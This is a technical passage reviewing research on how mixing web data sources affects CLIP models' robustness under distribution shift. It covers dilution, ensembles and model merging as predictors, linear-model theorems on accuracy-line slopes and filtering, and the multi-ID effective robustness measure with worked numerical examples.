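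When α was one half, the ensemble's accuracies fell on the same line as those of a single model trained on equal numbers of YFCC and LAION pairs. This held across the different shifts. It also held when Nguyen and colleagues averaged six models, each trained on 2.7 million pairs from one source, and compared them with a single model trained on all six samples. The CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 classifiers showed the same pattern. Training a separate model on each source therefore does not avoid dilution, at least when the models are weighted equally.

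In the simple linear model that Nguyen and colleagues analyse, averaging models' answers is equivalent to mixing their training data. Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025), in *MixMin*, prove a more general result for ideal models, those with the lowest possible error on their training distribution. For the usual classification loss, the ideal model for a mixture is the weighted average of the ideal models for its sources, provided that each input is equally common in every source.

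Web image sources do not meet that condition, as the dataset classifiers showed. When the inputs differ, the ideal prediction for a mixture is

p(class | image) = Σₛ λₛ pₛ(image) pₛ(class | image) / Σₛ λₛ pₛ(image)

Here λₛ is the share of source s in the mixture, and pₛ(image) is how common such an image is in that source. For a sketch, the formula gives most weight to the sources that contain many sketches, and for a holiday photograph it gives more to Flickr. An ensemble with fixed weights cannot make this adjustment. The mixed CLIP models were still observed to match such an ensemble, but the theorem does not imply that they would. Much larger models, trained on much more data, might suffer less dilution because they could learn to treat sketches and photographs differently.

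### Predicting a mixture's line without training on it

If an ensemble falls on the mixture's line, a dataset builder can find that line before training on the mixture. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of someone who has a model trained on 5 million YFCC and 5 million LAION pairs and is considering adding 5 million pairs from CC-12M. Instead of starting again with all 15 million pairs, the builder can train a model on the 5 million new pairs alone and average its class scores with those of the existing model. Across different stages of training, the averaged models fell on the same line as a single model trained on all 15 million.

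They repeated the test with smaller samples. The existing model had trained on 3 million YFCC and 3 million CC-12M pairs, and the new source was 3 million pairs from either Shutterstock or RedCaps. The prediction worked both times.

In these smaller tests, the existing and new models had equal weight, although the new source supplied only a third of the combined data. The ratio experiment showed that the line moves with the proportions, so equal weights should put the ensemble slightly too close to the new source. The reported match suggests that the method is accurate enough to predict roughly where a mixture's line will be, but perhaps not to distinguish a one-third share from a half.

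The method predicts which line the mixed model will fall on, and therefore whether adding CC-12M will raise or lower robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy. The model's position on that line, meaning its actual accuracy, still depends on the amount of data and the length of training. Thudi and colleagues found a related gap in their experiments on language and chemistry. They trained a model on each source using little compute, searched for the weights that made the combined outputs fit the target task best, and used those weights as the proportions of a new training mixture. In some cases the combined models were much less accurate than the model retrained on the mixture, yet the resulting proportions were still good. For a language model with 410 million parameters, finding the proportions took 0.15% of the compute used for the final training run.

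Other researchers average the models' parameters instead of their outputs, which is known as model merging. In *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024), the scores of merged language models predicted the scores of models trained on the corresponding mixtures, with a correlation of 0.989. Other ways of combining the same kind of evidence gave correlations as low as 0.759. *MergeMix* (2026) extends merging to choosing mixing ratios for language models.

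Merged models can rank data mixtures well even when their accuracy differs from that of models trained on those mixtures. *Merge to Mix* (2025) used merging to choose datasets for fine-tuning image classifiers, and its merged models were on average 6.3% more accurate than the models fine-tuned on the mixtures. Builders should therefore compare merged models with each other, not with models trained on the mixtures.

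### Advice to dataset builders

Based on these experiments, Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each candidate source separately on several shifts, then taking more data from the sources that do best. They suggest using ensembles to narrow down the possible mixtures before the expensive training run. They also recommend filtering noisy sources with an existing robust model, though their support for filtering was mostly theoretical at that point. They advise against sampling randomly from every available source to make a dataset more diverse.

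The advice to favour the better sources is easy to follow when one source is weak on every shift, as Wikipedia is. It is harder to follow for Shutterstock and RedCaps, which lead on different shifts. Whoever builds the dataset then has to decide how much each shift matters, because the experiments can't determine that.

The experiments also leave much untested. The largest mixture had only 30 million pairs, and every CLIP model had the same image encoder. Most importantly, all the mixtures were random samples. Someone building a dataset could instead take only the drawings from Shutterstock and only the household photographs from Reddit. Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing subsets with complementary strengths as a next step.

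### Mixtures chosen by content

Later experiments mixed kinds of images instead of whole websites. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) started with captioned photographs and added up to five other kinds of picture: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. They kept the training sets similar in size and tested the models on classes whose sketches had never appeared in training.

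| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the four other kinds, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes from the benchmark | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside the benchmark | 36.9% |
| All kinds, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and doodles to photographs raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, although the training data contained no sketches. It also raised effective robustness. This shows that mixing can greatly improve on a photograph-only dataset when the added pictures resemble those in the test. The result does not contradict dilution, which compares a mixture with its best source, because there was no model trained on clip art or paintings alone.

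The third row is more surprising, since adding sketches made the model slightly worse at recognising sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that, because the training sketches showed only certain classes, the model had learned to treat sketch style as evidence for those classes. Sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers could not mislead the model in this way, and adding those instead raised accuracy to 36.9%. The effect of adding a source can therefore depend on which objects it shows as well as its style. Kempf and colleagues also added the kinds of picture one at a time. Some helped a great deal, while others slightly lowered accuracy. Doodles remained hard to recognise however varied the rest of the data was.

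The main results come from one encoder, a ResNet-50. Kempf and colleagues found consistent results with two other encoders, two other sets of photographs and a different contrastive loss, which partly addresses this limitation.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a larger test, with 57 million image-text pairs from LAION and a vision transformer encoder. Replacing 13 million images in a photograph-only dataset with drawings, paintings and other renditions raised average accuracy on seven sets of renditions from 22.0% to 40.5%. Average accuracy on five sets of natural images stayed about the same, at 37.3% compared with 36.9%. Among the mixtures tested, the best overall results came from those in which neither photographs nor renditions made up more than about three-quarters of the data.

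Mixing already filtered data has helped in some experiments and hurt in others. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024) reports that combining two filtered sets of captions from one web crawl gave higher accuracy on ImageNet and its variants than using either set alone. For language models, however, *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that adding text from other sources to a carefully filtered web dataset lowered performance, even when the added text had gone through the same filter. This effect is stronger than dilution because it lowers the model's performance itself, whereas dilution changes its position relative to a trend line.

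## Why mixing averages robustness in a linear model

Nguyen and colleagues also found dilution in a classifier simple enough to analyse mathematically. It has two classes, a linear decision rule, and no captions or contrastive loss. If each source alone produces a model that beats guessing on the reference test, the mixture's accuracy line always lies between the lines of its sources.

Their analysis extends an earlier one in which Miller and colleagues tried to explain why accuracy lines exist. In the earlier model, a distribution shift multiplies the signal by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the class centres in a random direction. Any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction falls close to a line of slope α/γ. This slope depends only on the two test sets, so it cannot explain why Flickr and Common Crawl data produce different lines. Miller and colleagues noted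 that pretraining data might contain information about the direction of the shift, which could lift a classifier above the line. The newer analysis adds the training data to the formula.

### Sources, test sets and trained models

An image here is a list of d numbers, x, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two are related by

x = yθ + (‖θ‖/ρ) z

The vector θ is the centre of the +1 class, and −θ is the centre of the other. ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, z is random noise with independent entries of variance one, and ρ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. Each training source and each test set has its own θ and ρ. The direction of θ differs between two sources when different visual features correlate with the label in each.

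Training amounts to estimating θ. The simplest method averages y·x over n examples, which gives the true θ plus an error that shrinks as n grows:

θ̂ = θ + (ξ‖θ‖/(ρ√n)) z

ξ is 1 for plain averaging, and other values represent training methods with more or less random error. The model's prediction is the sign of ⟨x, θ̂⟩, the inner product of the image and the estimate.

### Why the amount of data cancels

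Let θ₁ and ρ₁ describe the reference test, and θ₂ and ρ₂ the shifted one. The slope of the accuracy line follows in four steps:

1. The model is right when y⟨x, θ̂⟩ is positive. This quantity sums independent noise over many coordinates, so it is close to normally distributed, with mean ⟨θ₁, θ̂⟩ and standard deviation ‖θ₁‖‖θ̂‖/ρ₁.
2. Reference accuracy is therefore Φ(ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ̂)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probit is the inverse of Φ, which is why it straightens the plots.
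3. In many dimensions, the training error is almost perpendicular to θ₁. It hardly changes the inner product but makes θ̂ longer, so cos(θ₁, θ̂) = κ cos(θ₁, θ), with κ = 1/√(1 + ξ²d/(ρ²n)).
4. The same factor κ appears in the accuracy on the shifted test, and dividing one probit by the other removes it.

This leaves

slope = cos(θ₂, θ) ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) ρ₁)

The result is Theorem 1 of Nguyen and colleagues, and it holds up to an error that vanishes as n and d grow together. Sample size, training method and noise in the training data affect accuracy only through κ, so changing them moves a model along the line without changing the slope. The published formula for accuracy uses ρ√n/(ξ√d) in place of κ, which is a good approximation only when training error is large. Both versions give the same slope, but under the full expression, even unlimited data from a given source cannot raise reference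 accuracy above Φ(ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)).

The ratio ρ₂/ρ₁ reflects how much harder the shifted test is, and it is the same for every source. Only the cosines depend on the training data. If the two tests point in the same direction and differ only in difficulty, the cosines cancel and all sources have the same line. This plausibly explains why all six web sources shared a line on ImageNet-V2.

### The mixture's slope as a weighted average

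Suppose a training set contains n_A examples from source A and n_B from source B. Its mean is

θ_mix = (n_A θ_A + n_B θ_B) / (n_A + n_B)

Putting θ_mix into the slope formula gives

S_mix = (w_A S_A + w_B S_B) / (w_A + w_B), where w_A = n_A⟨θ₁, θ_A⟩ and w_B = n_B⟨θ₁, θ_B⟩

S_A and S_B are the slopes of the two sources. Theorem 2 states only that the mixture's slope lies between them, but the same algebra also gives the weight on each. A source gets more weight if it supplies more examples or if its mean extends further in the reference direction. Changing the proportions moves the slope smoothly from one source's value to the other's, just as the line moved in the Flickr and Common Crawl experiments.

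A weighted average lies between the two values it averages only if both weights are positive. The published proof divides by these inner products without stating this condition. A negative weight means that a model trained on that source would do worse than guessing on the reference test. For instance, with reference direction (1, 0) and shifted direction (0.6, 0.8), sources with means (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) have slopes of 0.6 and −1.0, but their equal mixture has a slope of 2.2. The web sources probably meet the condition, since models trained on each of them score far above chance on ImageNet.

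### A worked example

We keep the same two test directions and give both tests equal noise. The first coordinate might stand for features of photographs and the second for outlines that matter more in sketches. Source A contains only the first kind of information, while source B contains some of both.

| Training data | Mean | Slope | Shifted accuracy at 84.1% reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
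| A | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 72.6% |
| B | (1, 0.4) | 0.92 | 82.1% |
| Equal mixture | (1, 0.2) | 0.76 | 77.6% |

B's slope, for example, is (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4)/1 = 0.92. The reference accuracy of 84.1% has a probit of 1, so each shifted accuracy is Φ(slope).

If B's signal is halved, so that its mean is (0.5, 0.2), B alone still has a slope of 0.92 because its direction is unchanged, but its weight in an equal mixture falls to half of A's. The mixture's slope drops to (0.60 + 0.5 × 0.92)/1.5, or about 0.71, and the builder would need twice as many examples from B as from A to get back to 0.76. Equal numbers of examples therefore do not always put the mixture's line halfway between the sources' lines.

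With two shifts, neither source may be best on both. Suppose A has slopes of 0.9 on sketches and 0.6 on household objects, and B has the reverse. An equal mixture has a slope of 0.75 on each. At 84.1% reference accuracy, a model trained on either source alone scores 81.6% on one shift and 72.6% on the other, while the mixed model scores 77.3% on both. Mixing therefore raises the lower score, reduces the higher one and hardly changes the average.

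Even with unlimited data, a mixture can beat its best source on both tests while lying on a lower line. To see this, give each source a quirk, a pattern that goes with the label in that source but appears in neither test. A photographer's watermark could play this role. With two extra coordinates for the quirks, A's mean becomes (1, 0, 1.5, 0) and B's becomes (1, 0.4, 0, 1.5). The slopes stay at 0.60 and 0.92. With ρ = 2 on both tests and unlimited training data, the accuracies are:

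| Training data | Reference accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86.6% | 74.7% |
| B | 86.1% | 84.0% |
| Equal mixture | 91.3% | 84.9% |

Mixing halves each quirk, which raises the maximum accuracy a model can reach. The mixed model is more accurate than B on both tests. But a model on B's line with the same reference accuracy as the mixed model, 91.3%, would score 89.4% on the shifted test. The mixed model scores 4.5 points lower than that, so its effective robustness relative to B's line is −4.5 points.

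### Filtering with a more robust model

Nguyen and colleagues apply the same argument to filtering. Suppose an existing model θ_pre has a higher slope than a model trained on the unfiltered data, and all the slopes are below 1, so a higher slope means a smaller loss under shift. The filter keeps each example with a probability that rises with y⟨x, θ_pre⟩, which is large when θ_pre confidently gives the right label.

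If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in all directions, this filter changes the average of the data only along θ_pre. Training on the remaining data gives, in expectation, θ_train + cθ_pre for some positive c, as if the builder had mixed in data from a source that points in the direction of the existing model. Theorem 2 then implies Theorem 3, which states that the filtered model's slope is higher than the unfiltered model's and no higher than the filter's. In the example above, filtering source A with a model that points along (1, 0.4), with c = 0.5, gives (1.5, 0.2), which has a slope of about 0.71. Stricter filtering would raise c, but the slope could not exceed 0.92.

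The theorem may explain the robustness of models trained on LAION, but only if the OpenAI CLIP model used to filter LAION has a steeper line than a model trained on unfiltered Common Crawl. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this condition and said that the theorem does not fully justify LAION's procedure. The condition is plausible, but if the CLIP model's line were less steep, filtering would make the line worse in this theory.

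Filtering also leaves fewer examples, which can lower accuracy even when the slope rises. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, study this effect in another linear classifier, where both the training labels and the filter can be wrong. They simulated small and large datasets with accurate and inaccurate labels. Discarding data helped only when the dataset was large and the labels were accurate. In the other three combinations, keeping everything gave the lowest error.

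Those simulations used a filter that kept hard examples, near the boundary between the classes, whereas Theorem 3 favours examples that the existing model finds easy. So the simulations don't show that CLIP-style filtering usually fails. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that, with abundant data and a fixed fraction to keep, an excellent filter should keep easy examples when the labels are poor and hard ones when they are accurate. Web captions are often poor labels, so this result somewhat supports LAION's choice.

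### How the share of matching pairs changes the gain

Neither of these theories includes captions, but Pareek, Oh and Du (2025) analyse image-text pairs in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*. In their model, each image and each caption is a noisy linear function of r hidden numbers that describe its content. In a share η of the n pairs, the image and caption have the same hidden numbers, and in the rest their hidden numbers are unrelated. Two linear encoders learn from the pairs with a simplified contrastive loss. The error is the distance between the directions the encoders recover and those that carry the content.

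Without filtering, the error is proportional to 1/(η√n), because mismatched pairs cancel out on average, which shrinks the shared signal in proportion to η while the random error stays at about 1/√n. With every mismatched pair removed, the error would be proportional to 1/√(ηn). Ignoring constants, if 30% of a million pairs match, training on all of them gives the same error as training on only 90,000 matching pairs, whereas perfect filtering would leave 300,000.

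Nobody has a perfect filter, so Pareek and colleagues study one built from the data itself. They train a first model on half the pairs, use it to score the other half, and train a second model on the pairs that score above a threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, the error is at most proportional to 1/√(ηn) when η is above about 1/r², which matches perfect filtering, and to 1/√n when η is below that.

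In the second case, the bound no longer depends on the share of matching pairs, so the filter can do better than keeping only the true matches. This is possible because some randomly assigned captions happen to suit their images, and these pairs score highly and carry useful information even though they count as mismatched. However, the guarantee holds only if the number of pairs grows in proportion to 1/η². If the share of matching pairs halves, training a first model that can filter reliably takes four times as much data.

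A simulation with 10,000 pairs, 30% of them matching, shows how much the threshold matters.

| Share of scored pairs kept | Error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 |
| 50% | 8.7 |
| 30% | 9.1 |
| 10% | 11.8 |
| 1% | 28.8 |

Filtering roughly halved the error, and the difference between keeping 30% and 50% of the data was within the variation between runs. Keeping only the top 1% was worse than no filtering because too little data remained.

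Unlike the filter in Theorem 3, this one needs no outside model and no advantage in robustness. But Pareek and colleagues measure how well the encoders recover the shared content, and don't test them under distribution shift. Their result explains why filtering can produce a better model, but doesn't show whether the accuracy line would move.

### What linear models leave out

The straight line depends on the assumption that noise has the same shape in both tests. Miller and colleagues checked this by adding two kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images, a line fitted the models' accuracies with an R² of 0.93. When the noise was independent in every pixel, the R² was 0.44. If a shift changes which parts of an image vary together, there may be no single slope to average.

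The theory also covers only two classes, and all its lines meet where both accuracies are at chance. The measured CLIP lines come only from models well above chance, so they don't show whether real lines meet there too.

A more serious problem is that a linear classifier applies the same θ̂ to every image. This forces it to average, because whatever it learns from Flickr also changes how it classifies sketches. A neural network does not have this limitation. Experiments show dilution in CLIP models anyway, but the linear theory explains it only by analogy.

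There is some theory for non-linear encoders, though it concerns badly matched captions rather than mixtures of web sources. *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, analyses encoders with one hidden layer. When many captions contain irrelevant details, such as the price of a car in a photograph, individual neurons learn a mixture of the true feature and the irrelevant one, and the model cannot tell the two apart. The remedy they study trains a caption writer on a small set of good pairs and replaces a web caption whenever the new one matches the image better. On slightly altered images, the error rate stays constant for a model trained on the original captions, but approaches zero as the number of features grows for one trained on the improved captions.

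In Sun and colleagues' simulations, the model had 50 features to learn. With improved captions, it separated nearly all of them when irrelevant details accompanied features 30% of the time, but far fewer at 35%. They also shuffled some of the captions in a dataset of real images and retrained the last layer of a CLIP model. The more captions they shuffled, the more alike the neurons became and the less accurate the model was.

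## Measuring robustness when models have different training data

Nearly every comparison so far has used ImageNet accuracy as the reference. Shi and colleagues found that the choice of reference can change which models look more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models had higher effective robustness when the reference test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models did when the reference test came from YFCC. They proposed predicting accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on both reference tests. Under that measure, most of the effective robustness that earlier studies had found in CLIP models disappeared.

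### The same models under two reference tests

The comparison covers 36 ImageNet models and 13 YFCC models, and each group forms a clear accuracy line. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC line is higher except at extremely low accuracies, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' earlier report. The ImageNet line is higher over most of the range when YFCC is the reference.

Two invented models show how this can happen.

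| Invented model | ImageNet | YFCC test | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| Trained on YFCC | 52% | 45% | 48% |

The YFCC and ImageNet models both score 48% on the shifted test. The YFCC model has the lower ImageNet accuracy, so it looks more robust when ImageNet is the reference. The reverse is true when YFCC is the reference. A model usually does worse on a reference test that doesn't match its training data, so the accuracy line predicts a low shifted accuracy that the model can easily exceed.

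The order doesn't reverse on every shift. On ImageNet-R, the YFCC models lose their advantage when YFCC is the reference, but the ImageNet models don't overtake them. The choice of reference also doesn't change accuracy on the shifted data, so a model that recognises more sketches than another still does so under any reference test.

### Test sets made from captions

YFCC and LAION have captions but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues created labelled test sets from them. They searched YFCC's tags and LAION's full captions (LAION has no tags) for ImageNet class names, and kept an image only if its text matched exactly one class. From every class with at least 100 labelled images, they moved 50 from the training data to the test set. This gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes for LAION. Each comparison uses only the classes shared by all its test sets.

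Nobody checked these labels by hand, and matching words can produce wrong ones. For example, "puma" is another name for the cougar, an ImageNet class, but on the web it usually refers to the sportswear brand. Errors like this lower every model's accuracy, but they may lower it less for caption-trained models, which have learned how web pages use the word. If so, these models would score too well on their own reference test, and the two-reference measure would underestimate their effective robustness. Shi and colleagues accept that human labels would be better, but argue that the automatic ones already give reasonable results.

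### Why images chosen by caption look unlike ImageNet

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) used a stricter version of the same procedure to study how ImageNet differs from web data. They searched the captions of LAION-400M for ImageNet's class names and found 21 million matching images. To remove cases like the sportswear brand, they kept only captions whose CLIP text vector was very similar to that of the class's name and dictionary definition. They also dropped images that matched several classes or had the class name printed in the picture. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 classes.

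Models trained on ImageNet score 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Weighting classes by their frequency in LAIONet lowers accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, partly because these models do worse on the more common objects. LAIONet's images do not seem harder in general, since CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differs by only about 2 points between the two datasets. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that CLIP may have an advantage here because a CLIP text encoder helped select the images. When they selected images with a different text encoder, ImageNet models lost 10 to 15 points.

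In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images resemble each other significantly less than ImageNet's do, and the ImageNet models do worst in the classes where this difference is largest.

Shirali and Hardt trace this difference to how the images were chosen. ImageNet's annotators looked at each candidate picture and decided whether it showed the class, which favours typical, easily recognised examples. LAIONet's selection used only the caption. A caption such as "our ostrich" carries little information about pose, lighting or background, so selecting by caption can do little to narrow them. Three experiments support this explanation:

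- ImageNet-V2 exists in three versions, whose images were chosen on average by 73%, 85% and 93% of the annotators who saw them. The version with the least agreement is the most varied and the most like LAIONet.
- The recovered Flickr captions of ImageNet photographs often fail to explain why a photograph is in its class. When a caption matches its own class poorly, at least 5% of the other categories match it better on average.
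- Shirali and Hardt looked up the LAION image whose caption was closest to each recovered ImageNet caption. The images they found were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes.

The third experiment has a weakness, since many ImageNet captions had no close match in LAION and the recovered text may be incomplete. The first is more convincing because it changes only how strictly people judged the images.

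ImageNet and YFCC-15M both draw on Flickr, but people selected ImageNet's photographs by looking at them, while YFCC-15M's makers selected photographs by their accompanying text. This difference helps explain why models trained on the two datasets fall on different lines. It also explains why neither reference test is neutral, since ImageNet is a distribution shift for a model trained on web captions, and a caption-matched web test is one for a model trained on ImageNet.

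### Predicting shifted accuracy from two references

Shi and colleagues call their measure multi-ID effective robustness, where ID stands for in-distribution. It uses one reference test for each training dataset in the comparison. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests, the predicted accuracy on the shifted test is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

and the model's effective robustness is its actual shifted accuracy minus β(x, y). On the logit scale, this replaces the accuracy line with a plane. Taori and colleagues had already allowed for this kind of extension, noting that the baseline might depend on more than standard accuracy.

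Suppose w_x = 0.3, w_y = 0.7 and b = −0.5, with ImageNet as the first reference and LAION as the second. An ImageNet model that scores 70% on ImageNet and 45% on the LAION test has logits of 0.847 and −0.201, so the plane predicts expit(−0.386), or 40.5%, on the shifted test. A LAION model that scores 40% on ImageNet and 60% on the LAION test has logits of −0.405 and 0.405, so the plane predicts 41.6%. The two models are 30 points apart on ImageNet, but their predicted accuracies on the shifted test are almost the same. If the LAION model scores 43% on the shifted test, its effective robustness is only +1.4 points.

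Fitting a plane requires many models with different combinations of the two accuracies. Shi and colleagues trained ResNet classifiers on ImageNet, and CLIP models with ResNet encoders on YFCC-15M and on 15 million LAION pairs. To vary the accuracy, they also trained models on random subsets of 5% to 50% of each dataset. They added three vision transformers trained on ImageNet and discarded models that scored below 5% on ImageNet.

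More than half of the models in each fit were trained on mixed data (54 of 103 in the YFCC comparison and 56 of 107 in the LAION comparison). Models trained on a single dataset tend to have one reference accuracy that is high for their size and one that is low. Mixing ImageNet with web data in various proportions produces combinations in between, which keeps the plane from depending only on the two extremes. Leaving the mixed models out of the fit made little difference on most tests. The largest change was on ObjectNet in the LAION comparison, where including them in the fit reduced the average error for the mixed models from 2.91 points to 1.47.

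### What disappears

With the second reference, the average effective robustness of the LAION models falls from 5.96 points to 0.00. The table gives the averages for both groups in that comparison.

| Shifted test | ImageNet models, one reference | LAION models, one reference | ImageNet models, two references | LAION models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −1.21 | +1.42 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
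| ImageNet-R | −9.45 | +9.48 | −0.54 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.63 | +8.71 | −0.72 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | −1.90 | +4.24 | +1.14 | +1.77 |
| Average | −5.05 | +5.96 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

The single-reference baseline here is one line through all 107 models, whereas earlier work used a line through ImageNet classifiers alone. The 5.96 points therefore understate the full gap between the groups, which averages 11 points. The gap reaches almost 19 points on ImageNet-R, but using two references shrinks it there to about a tenth of a point.

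The average error for LAION is 0.00 because positive and negative errors cancel out, ranging from −1.10 on ImageNet-Sketch to +1.77 on ObjectNet. For YFCC, the average falls from 2.59 to 0.77 points, with about one point remaining on each of ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and close to zero on ImageNet-V2.

Predictions for individual models also improve. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explains little of the variation on ImageNet-R, with an R² of 0.216 and an average error of 9.23 points. Adding the LAION test as a predictor raises the R² to 0.982 and cuts the error to 1.32 points. On ImageNet-Sketch, the R² rises from 0.281 to 0.937. With 107 models and three parameters, chance alone can't explain improvements this large, even though an extra predictor always improves a fit somewhat.

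### What remains

Shi and colleagues then applied the planes to models they had not used in the fits. Some were public CLIP models from the OpenCLIP project, and others came from the makers of SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with the image-only method SimCLR. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned their own CLIP models on ImageNet, both in the ordinary way and with WiSE-FT, which averages the parameters of the model before and after fine-tuning.

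| Model | Pretraining data | Average, one reference | Average, two references | Test furthest from zero, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | LAION-400M | +22.59 | +1.30 | +7.49 (ImageNet-R) |
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | +5.98 | +1.26 | +3.12 (ImageNet-R) |
| CLIP from SLIP's makers | YFCC | +5.35 | −1.34 | −4.16 (ImageNet-Sketch) |
| SLIP | YFCC | +10.56 | +3.19 | +5.75 (ImageNet-R) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | LAION, 15 million | −1.29 | +2.01 | +7.50 (ImageNet-Sketch) |
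| WiSE-FT | LAION, 15 million | +8.29 | +4.68 | +10.21 (ImageNet-Sketch) |
| WiSE-FT | YFCC | +3.30 | +1.63 | +4.41 (ImageNet-Sketch) |

The OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M are the hardest test because they were trained on about 27 times as many distinct pairs as the largest LAION models in the fit. Predicting their ImageNet-R accuracy from ImageNet accuracy alone gives a value almost 40 points too low. Using two references reduces the error to 7.49 points. The remaining error could reflect real robustness, or the relationship may curve outside the range of the models used to fit the plane. The OpenCLIP models also use a vision transformer as the image encoder, while all the CLIP models in the fit use ResNets.

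SLIP and WiSE-FT keep larger average gains than the plain CLIP models. But SLIP's gain varies by almost 5 points between models on ImageNet-R and disappears on ImageNet-V2. SLIP trains on altered images as well as the originals, and WiSE-FT edits a model's parameters directly, so the training distribution is unclear in both cases. Shi and colleagues therefore decline to call either method robust.

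The measure can also work less well for fine-tuned models. For LAION models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, using the second reference raises the average error of the predictions for ImageNet-Sketch from 4.78 to 7.50 points. The plane comes from models trained on one dataset or on a mixture, so it may not hold for models trained on two datasets one after the other.

### Whether the second reference removes the effect itself

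A test set drawn from LAION contains the same kinds of images as LAION. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* argues that LAION improves accuracy on sketches because it includes sketches. If so, a model trained on LAION will do well on both the LAION test and ImageNet-Sketch. Adjusting for accuracy on the LAION test would then remove the gain from including sketches, which is the effect a dataset builder wants to measure.

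We can make this exact with the linear model from the previous section, where source A had mean (1, 0) and source B had mean (1, 0.4). The reference test pointed along (1, 0) and the shifted test along (0.6, 0.8). We now add a second reference test drawn from B.

| Training data | First reference | Test drawn from B | Shifted test | Predicted from both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 82.3% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
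| Equal mixture | 84.1% | 84.2% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| B | 84.1% | 85.9% | 82.1% | 82.1% |

At the same accuracy on the first reference, a model trained on B scores 9.5 points higher on the shifted test than one trained on A. Yet all three models have a multi-ID effective robustness of exactly zero, because on the probit scale their shifted accuracy equals −1.4 times their accuracy on the first reference plus 2.15 times their accuracy on the second.

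The fit would also be perfect with other numbers. In the linear model, each test's probit accuracy is proportional to the inner product of the test direction with the training mean, and the constant that depends on the amount of data is the same for all tests. If every training set is a mixture of A and B, its mean has the form sθ_A + tθ_B. Two numbers, s and t, then determine all three probit accuracies, so the accuracies lie on a plane. The only requirement is that the ratio of the inner products with θ_A and θ_B differs between the two reference tests. A larger gap between A and B on the shifted test changes the plane's weights but not the quality of the fit.

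If CLIP models behave roughly like the linear model, we would expect averages near zero whichever dataset was better for sketches. Models trained on mixtures of the two datasets would not reveal a difference either, since they lie on the same plane. Real networks need not follow this theory, but the measured R² of 0.982 shows that they nearly do on ImageNet-R. It does not show that ImageNet and LAION are equally good sources for recognising renditions.

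Dataset builders can use effective robustness, with ImageNet as the reference, to find which source gives higher accuracy on shifted data among models that are equally good on ImageNet. Multi-ID effective robustness measures whether a model does better on unfamiliar images than its accuracy on familiar ones would predict. A LAION model can have a large advantage on the first measure and none on the second if its skill with sketches comes from training on similar pictures. Shi and colleagues concluded that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than ordinary classifiers. That conclusion is well supported if robustness means generalising beyond the training data, but it does not imply that all sources are equal.

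*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the same difficulty for pretrained models in general. When the pretraining data may resemble the test data, a drop in accuracy measures how far the test data is from everything the model has seen, rather than from the dataset that researchers call the training set.

Some evidence also suggests that robustness measured against ImageNet corresponds to something inside the models. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found outlier features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors with unusually large values, only in models that were robust to the ImageNet shifts. This does not establish what causes the robustness, but it makes it less likely that the difference between models comes only from using ImageNet as the reference.

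### Consequences for comparing web sources

Shi and colleagues compared ImageNet with YFCC and ImageNet with LAION, but never included YFCC and LAION in the same fit, so their results do not directly test Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of six web sources. None of the six CLIP models in that comparison was trained on ImageNet, so none had the advantage of a reference test that exactly matched its training data.

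Some sources may still be closer to ImageNet than others. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, which could raise a Flickr-trained model's ImageNet accuracy without helping it with sketches. The model's line would then look lower than with another reference test. This could explain part of YFCC's weak results, but not all of them. In the *DataComp* runs, YFCC also trailed Shutterstock in raw accuracy on the shifted sets, which doesn't depend on a reference test.

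Comparing all six sources with the new measure would require a labelled test set from each and many more models. Shi and colleagues already use more than a hundred models for each pair of datasets. They say that their formula extends to more than two datasets in principle, but they leave the problem of the resources required to future work.

The method also requires researchers to know what each model was trained on, so they can't apply it to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training data is private. It assumes that the reference tests are closer to one another than to the shifted test. This assumption is reasonable for ImageNet and YFCC when the shifted test consists of sketches, but less so for a source made up largely of drawings, such as part of Shutterstock.

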